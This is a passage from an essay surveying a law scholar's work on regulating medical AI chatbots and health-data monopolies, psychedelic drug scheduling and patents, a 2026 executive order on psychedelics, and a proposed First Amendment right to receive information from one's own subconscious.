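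The third article, *FTC Regulation of AI-Generated Medical Disinformation* (*JAMA*, 2024), is about deliberate falsehoods. In *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance* (2024), researchers had already used one public language model to produce 102 misleading blog articles in 65 minutes.

Malpractice law and HIPAA don't help here, because someone who writes a false article has no patient and may hold no medical records. The First Amendment also protects many false statements from government punishment. It gives much less protection to deceptive advertising, which is why Marks and Haupt looked to the FTC. The agency is well placed to pursue sellers who promote weight loss products with fake videos of doctors, a growing practice described in EMARKETER's *Doctor deepfakes prompt AMA policy framework*. It has much less power over people who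 spread false vaccine claims but sell nothing.

In KFF Health News' *'Dr. Google' Meets Its Match* (2023), Marks said the greatest danger was that companies would design chatbots to steer patients toward particular drugs or services. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat some secret steering of AI answers as deception, according to Paubox's *FTC says secretly steering AI outputs may mislead users*. That could cover a chatbot that quietly promotes a sponsor's drug. But the proposal also covers companies that alter answers to satisfy state AI rules without saying so, and most of the new protections for patients have come from state rules.

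### Power over behavior

In *Biosupremacy* (2021), Marks turns from medical products to the companies that hold the data. The paper begins by noting that five leading technology companies had bought more than 600 firms since 2001, and that antitrust enforcement had not stopped them. Each purchase can add a new source of information, such as a watch that measures the wearer's pulse or a speaker that picks up sound in the home.

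Marks argues that the devices collect data and AI sorts people into ever narrower groups by health, religion or sexuality. The companies then use what they have learned to influence those people through personalized feeds, advertisements and "dark patterns," which are designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make. In his view, a company with enough users can shift what a whole population considers normal. Marks calls this capacity "biopower," a term from the philosopher Michel Foucault, and a monopoly on it "biosupremacy."

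Antitrust regulators usually ask whether a merger will raise prices or weaken competition in a particular market, so they may see little problem when a search company buys a maker of fitness trackers, especially if its main services are free. Marks wants them to count surveillance and manipulation as harms that make a product worse. He would also revive the review of conglomerate mergers, which join companies in different markets and which regulators stopped policing in the 1970s. He wants regulators to block mergers that concentrate biopower, ban dark patterns and require data silos to keep information from one market out of others.

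Marks's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that companies influence people to the claim that they control them. Even Target's pregnant customers decided for themselves what to buy. But his remedies don't depend on the second claim, because a merger can threaten privacy even if the company controls nobody.

The silos already had a precedent. When the European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit in December 2020, it required Google to keep Fitbit users' health data separate from its advertising data for ten years. American antitrust law has tended to favor sharing data instead. In September 2025, a federal judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, which may help them compete but spreads data that Marks would rather confine.

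### Health chatbots under current law

One argument against strict regulation is that it could hurt people who can't easily see a doctor. In the KFF article, the Emory University eye specialist Nieraj Jain said that people were already using ChatGPT to fill gaps in care. His team had found that it compared well with doctors on a set of eye complaints and did far better than WebMD's symptom checker. Rules that kept chatbots like ChatGPT off the market would send some patients back to the symptom checker. Marks called a slight improvement on internet searches "a little bit of a disappointing bar" and objected to using chatbots as a "band-aid" for a failing health system.

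His standard makes sense for patients who have a doctor to compare the chatbot with, but for others the realistic alternative may be a search engine or nothing. John Ayers, an epidemiologist quoted in the same article, suggested that regulators require companies to show that their chatbots improve patients' health, which he thought would quickly lead to randomized trials.

In November 2025, the FDA asked a panel of outside experts how to judge mental health treatments that use generative AI, none of which it had yet approved. McKay (2025), in *A New Mental Health Rx?*, reports that the panel was most comfortable with a chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, and uneasy about one for children or one sold without a prescription. Members wanted rigorous studies, a button to reach a human and limits on use. John Torous, who had disagreed with Marks about Facebook, proposed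 comparing a therapy chatbot with a mindfulness app or a bot that talks about the weather, because people often feel better after using almost anything.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, is for neither. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that the FDA can consider how a product works and how people use it, despite such disclaimers. They say that a company that knows users will seek diagnoses, and does nothing to stop them, has in effect designed a diagnostic tool. Their reasoning would bring ChatGPT Health under FDA oversight, but a court might not accept that a missing safeguard proves intent.

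States have moved faster, but in different directions. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, though licensed therapists may still use AI for support tasks. Utah lets a chatbot evaluate patients and renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs on its own, according to Law360. Martin and Peile count more than 200 state AI laws, most of them on transparency, consumer protection and child safety. A December 2025 executive order authorized the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

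Courts may settle some of the remaining questions. In July 2026 a former Florida pastor, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI for practicing medicine without a license, as Doximity's *What Happens When Chatbots Give Medical Advice?* reports. Marks had suggested using the same legal theory against companies that infer people's illnesses. Winters says that during a dizzy spell, ChatGPT told him to take it easy and said he would recover with time. OpenAI replied that its terms forbid using the product for diagnosis or treatment and that newer models are better at recognizing when someone needs professional care, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*.

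Marks seems to have taken little part in these recent debates. His CV on the Florida State University College of Law website lists no article, talk or interview specifically about AI from 2025. Its last entries on the subject are from late 2024, when he and Haupt presented and published their work on disinformation. Regulators and legislators have begun to act on his concerns about untested medical chatbots and hidden commercial influence, but have done much less about the privacy of what people tell consumer chatbots.

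## Drug law, psychedelics and freedom of thought

While courts and agencies were starting to address medical chatbots, Marks was writing mostly about drugs. Much of this work concerns a circular problem in federal law. A drug can't easily leave Schedule I without large trials, but being in Schedule I makes those trials slow and expensive.

In a 2018 article in the *NYU Journal of Legislation and Public Policy*, Marks wrote about the obstacles to psychedelic medicine. In 2020 he wrote about how the government should regulate controlled substances during the mental health crisis that came with COVID-19. In *Drug scheduling limits access to essential medicines and should be reformed* (2023), he and his Harvard colleague Carmel Shachar argued that patients and scientists should be able to get beneficial medicines, including marijuana and psilocybin.

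Schedule I is an obstacle, but some drugs have reached late-stage trials despite it. The company Lykos completed such trials of MDMA and applied to the FDA for approval. When the agency's advisers criticized the evidence in June 2024, Marks called this a "temporary setback." Two months later the FDA turned the drug down and asked for more research. The immediate problem was the quality of the trials, although MDMA's Schedule I status may help explain why they were small.

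The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited the 2020 article in *AIMS Institute v. Garland*. The case concerned the Right to Try Act of 2018, which lets some patients with life-threatening illnesses take a drug that the FDA hasn't approved if it has completed the first phase of human trials. Sunil Aggarwal, a palliative care doctor in Seattle, wanted to use the act to give psilocybin to people with advanced cancer. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) said in a letter that it couldn't exempt Aggarwal from the Controlled Substances Act, and Aggarwal's clinic sued. In January 2022 the court dismissed the case because the letter wasn't a final decision that it could review. Doctors and patients seeking psilocybin under the Right to Try Act lost again in the Ninth Circuit in 2025, as Marks noted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Executive Order on Psychedelics*.

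### State programs and their clients' data

Marks also worked on ways around the federal system. In October 2020 he published an article in *Slate* urging Oregon to vote for legal psilocybin services, and after voters agreed he joined the state's advisory board and helped design the program. POPLAR opened during that work, with funding from the Saisei Foundation, a charity founded by the author and investor Tim Ferriss. POPLAR's first agenda included research ethics, patents, federal funding and access to treatment.

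Oregon lets adults take psilocybin under supervision at a licensed center, without a diagnosis or prescription. Marks warned in *JAMA* in 2023 that such programs were on a "collision course" with the FDA. Under federal law, a product sold as a treatment for disease is a drug and needs FDA approval. A center that advertises psilocybin for depression would therefore violate the rules on unapproved drugs as well as the ban on Schedule I substances. Oregon partly avoids this problem by treating the sessions as nonmedical, but many clients come because they are ill.

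The conflict hasn't happened yet. Oregon was still revising its rules in December 2026, and New Mexico was writing its own. Some state laws avoid the conflict altogether. Texas, for example, has put public money into clinical trials of the psychedelic ibogaine, which would go through the FDA in the usual way. Marks treats such research laws as a separate type in *State Drug Laws*, his 2024 article in the *Fordham Law Review*.

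State programs also create the kind of health data that worried Marks in his work on technology companies. On November 2, 2022, six days before Colorado voted on its program, he published "Seeking Psychedelics? Check the Data Privacy Clause" in *WIRED*. A psilocybin center may hold notes on a client's trauma, medications and behavior during a session. If the center isn't a healthcare provider under HIPAA, that law doesn't protect the notes, which also record a federal crime. The following January, Marks commented in the press on an Oregon bill to collect client data. Without some data, the state can't find out whether its program is safe. Legislators eventually passed a version that lets clients opt out.

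### Patents on old drugs

Marks returned to his first legal specialty in *Patents on Psychedelics*, a 2022 essay with I. Glenn Cohen in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*. A patent lets its owner exclude competitors for about twenty years in exchange for disclosing something new. Marks and Cohen argue that the US patent office is poorly equipped to judge which psychedelic inventions are new. Examiners look for earlier descriptions of an invention, known as prior art. But underground therapists avoided publishing for fear of arrest, and Indigenous communities often passed on their knowledge by word of mouth.

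Their most striking example is an application in which the British company Compass claimed methods of giving psilocybin in a room with muted colors and soft furniture, or with a therapist holding the patient's hand. Critics replied that therapists had worked this way for decades. In 2021 the patent office also granted a patent on treating food allergies with psychedelics, although nobody had shown that this works, because applicants don't have to prove that a treatment is effective.

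Nobody can patent psilocybin as it occurs in mushrooms, but companies can patent a new crystal form of it or a new way to make it. Marks and Cohen cite ketamine as a warning. Ketamine, a cheap anesthetic used since the 1960s, is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules. A company isolated one of them, esketamine, and sold it as a new, patented treatment for depression. Even a weak patent can keep competitors out, since fighting one in court can cost millions of dollars. Schedule I adds to the problem because a competitor also needs the DEA's permission to do research.

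Marks and Cohen suggest that companies pledge not to enforce some patents, that researchers build libraries of prior art, and that the patent office raise its standards. They also consider treating psychedelics as basic scientific tools that deserve only limited patent protection. Companies answer that they need patents to recover the cost of trials. The example of ketamine partly supports their argument, because no company had much reason to pay for large trials of a generic drug. In 2022 the patent office's appeal board declined to review two of Compass's psilocybin patents that a nonprofit had challenged, a setback for critics who had been confident the patents would fail.

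### Who has the power to schedule a drug

Marks's most detailed work on scheduling examines which officials decide. The Nixon administration's first draft of the Controlled Substances Act gave the attorney general sole authority. Doctors and scientists objected, and Congress gave the scientific and medical questions to the health department, now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The attorney general has since passed the remaining authority to the DEA. In *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, Marks (2025) argues that this division has collapsed and that police officials now make scientific decisions.

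Before the DEA proposes to schedule a drug, it must normally ask HHS for an evaluation. If HHS recommends against controlling the drug, the DEA can't control it. Everyone accepts this veto, but the two agencies disagree about what happens when HHS recommends a particular schedule. The statute makes HHS's recommendations "binding" on scientific and medical matters. HHS believes they bind the DEA until the scheduling process ends, while the DEA believes they bind it only until it publishes a proposed rule.

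In April 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which settles disputes between agencies, agreed with the DEA on this point, though it said the DEA still owed HHS "significant deference." The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026) describes the outcome as a win for the DEA but leaves out that the office also made an important concession by accepting HHS's looser test for an accepted medical use, which a drug can pass without FDA approval.

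Marks has a good reply to the claim that HHS's recommendations stop binding the DEA when rulemaking begins. Their only purpose is to shape the DEA's rule, so if they lapsed then, they would never bind the agency to anything. He is less convincing about hearings. The law gives companies a hearing before the DEA schedules their drug, and the DEA says it must consider any scientific evidence they bring. Marks suggests that it could exclude evidence that contradicts HHS as irrelevant, but then a manufacturer that thought HHS had made a scientific mistake couldn't use the hearing to prove it. The binding clause also covers only scientific matters, and it isn't obvious that choosing a schedule is purely scientific.

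Marks wants HHS to use its veto more often and to consult a wider range of public health experts. He says Congress could clarify the law, the president could ask the Office of Legal Counsel to reconsider, and courts could stop deferring to the DEA now that the Supreme Court has told them to interpret statutes for themselves. But HHS also oversees the FDA, whose computer model of kratom he severely criticized. Shifting power to health officials would improve decisions only if their science were better than it was in that case.

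David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, objects to the scheduling criteria themselves. In *Two Paths to Drug Reform* (Balkinization, 2026), he argues that they ignore almost everything except a few medical considerations. On this view, the government would still be applying the wrong criteria even if it followed HHS perfectly. With Matthew Lawrence, he proposes new schedules that would regulate drug markets instead of punishing users.

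### The 2026 executive order

On April 18, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order to speed up research on psychedelics and access to them. Marks and Cohen discussed it in a joint interview with the Petrie-Flom Center. Marks compared the order with existing law and found that some of it would change little.

The order requires the FDA and DEA to create a way for eligible patients to get experimental psychedelics, including ibogaine, through the Right to Try Act. Ibogaine is popular with veterans' groups but can cause dangerous heart problems. Marks called its inclusion surprising, since it has arguably not completed a first phase of trials, the act's basic safety condition. The FDA has resisted ibogaine research, and most of the studies took place abroad. Marks thought the provision might matter more for psilocybin, the drug at issue in the Ninth Circuit cases.

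The White House also promised that the attorney general would begin reviewing a drug after successful final-stage trials, so that rescheduling could follow soon after FDA approval. Marks pointed out that the DEA already has to reschedule a drug within 90 days of approval, so the new policy could save three months at most. He also endorsed an argument by the law professor Robert Mikos that a president can request a scheduling review but can't dictate its result. Presidents have more influence over budgets and enforcement priorities.

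Marks thought $50 million in matching funds for state research might be a response to Texas. The state had set aside the same amount for ibogaine, failed to find a suitable partner, and then said it would pay the full $100 million itself. Marks added that $50 million doesn't pay for much clinical research.

Cohen was more interested in whether patients could get and afford the drugs. The order says the FDA "shall" give certain psychedelics vouchers for a one- to two-month review, but only if they meet the voucher program's criteria, which leave the FDA much discretion. Cohen worried that insurers might take a fast approval as a sign of weak evidence. He also said the FDA's safety conditions would largely determine the cost, because a drug taken in a supervised clinic is very different from one that a family doctor can prescribe, as with Prozac. Both men criticized the order for ignoring religious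 groups that use psychedelics.

By late 2026 the order had affected the DEA's annual production quotas. Psychedelics Today's *Psychedelic News Briefing* (2026) gives these figures, in grams.

| Drug | 2026 quota in force | Proposed revision for 2026 | Proposed for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin | 50,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Psilocin, which the body makes from psilocybin | 80,000 | 93,600 | 93,600 |
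| MDMA | 12,000 | No change | 33,296 |
| Ibogaine | 210 | No change | 12,002 |

The DEA said the 2026 increases reflected manufacturers' interest in developing drugs for trials in response to the order. This fits Marks's view that presidents can influence drug policy without rescheduling anything. The proposed ibogaine quota for 2027 is 57 times the current one, so the order's emphasis on that drug may matter more for research than for Right to Try.

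Psilocybin was still unapproved at the start of December, but the nonprofit Usona Institute had applied to the FDA to use it to treat major depression. Cohen's question about payment was also becoming practical, because the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, whose reports insurers use when negotiating prices, had begun assessing Compass's version of the drug.

### A right to subconscious information

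Most of Marks's proposals on drugs would need action from an agency or legislature. His work on freedom of thought could give individuals a claim against the government itself. Marks (2024), in *Cognitive Content Moderation*, argues that the First Amendment protects a right to receive information from one's own subconscious. The argument has five steps:

1. The First Amendment protects receiving information as well as expressing it. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court threw out a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home, and rejected the idea of giving government "the power to control men's minds."
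2. Information also flows within a person's brain. Marks relies on neuroscience here, and treats the movement of subconscious material into awareness as a form of communication.
3. Psychedelics and some technologies can help that information flow. People with mental health problems who take psychedelics may gain insights about themselves.
4. A government that blocks the flow, or restricts the substances and technologies that assist it, is therefore interfering with the right to receive information.
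5. Drug law favors some mental states over others, much as a social media company removes some posts and leaves others up. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, and should treat this "thought moderation" the same way.

American courts often praise freedom of thought but have no established test for deciding when a law violates it. Marks describes thinking as a flow of information because courts could then apply the tests they already use for speech.

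Deepak Sarma, a scholar affiliated with Harvard's work on psychedelics and religion, shows what the right might mean in practice in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Dying, Addiction, and Psychedelics* (2026). Sarma describes "Aldous," a man with the fatal nerve disease ALS who qualifies for medical aid in dying in New York. Aldous wants to take LSD in his last week, hoping to face death differently. State law allows him to end his life, but he can get the LSD only if someone breaks the law for him. Sarma also cites Marks and Cohen's observation that the FDA records changes in perception as adverse events and treats pleasant effects as a sign that people may abuse the drug.

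The ban is hard to defend on safety grounds in Aldous's case, but the example shows that the law can be cruel, not that it restricts speech. The FDA may track hallucinations because they can frighten or injure patients, whatever their content. *Stanley* is also a risky precedent for Marks, since the Court said in a footnote that its decision didn't affect the government's power to ban possession of narcotics. And the cases on receiving information usually involve another person who wants to communicate. Treating the subconscious as that other person is ingenious, but judges may see it as a metaphor.

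### Epistemic discovery and the limits of the right

Pozen and his Columbia colleague Jeremy Kessler agree that the First Amendment might protect some use of psychedelics, but would base the claim on "epistemic discovery," the process by which people gain and share knowledge. In the abstract that Balkinization published in March 2026, they say "cognitive liberty," the right to control one's own mind, would cover almost any drug and fits no existing legal test.

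The second objection doesn't really apply to Marks, who chose the language of information so that existing tests would fit. The first does, because alcohol and heroin also change how information moves through the brain, and Marks needs a reason to protect psilocybin but not them. Kessler and Pozen can say that psychedelics are better at producing knowledge, but they then have to explain how a judge would tell knowledge from a convincing illusion, which people on psychedelics can also have.

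Courts would also apply different tests under the two theories. Marks regards drug prohibition as a restriction on content, a kind of law that courts rarely uphold. Kessler and Pozen would use the milder test for laws that burden the flow of information without targeting any message. The government would win more often under their approach, which may make judges more willing to adopt it. They wrote their essay for a Cornell symposium on freedom of thought, where Marks presented his own follow-up, "Refocusing Freedom of Thought," in November 2025. His CV on the Florida State University College of Law website lists two works as due in 2026: that article, in the *Cornell Law Review*, and a book, *Psychedelic Law and Politics*, from Yale University Press.

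Another way to limit the right is to spell out when the government may override it. *Cognitive Compelling Interests*, a 2025 piece in the *Columbia Law Review*, warns that judges may reject the right entirely if they fear it would legalize every drug for every purpose. It lists interests that courts have already accepted in other cases, such as protecting children, public health and public safety, and preventing addiction. A ban on selling heroin to teenagers would then be easy to defend. Rules that ensure people make informed choices, such as Oregon's requirement that clients attend a preparation session before taking psilocybin, should also be easier to defend. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, calls this approach "soft paternalism."

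The Columbia piece also raises a problem for Marks's work on technology. In "Biosupremacy," Marks had called for laws against addictive or manipulative products, but companies could use a broad freedom of thought to challenge such laws. The Supreme Court used a constitutional freedom of contract in a similar way in the early twentieth century, when it struck down laws that protected workers. Because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, Marks's theory gives a user no direct claim against a platform that manipulates her. The platform, however, might argue that a law limiting its personalized feed interferes with her right to receive information.
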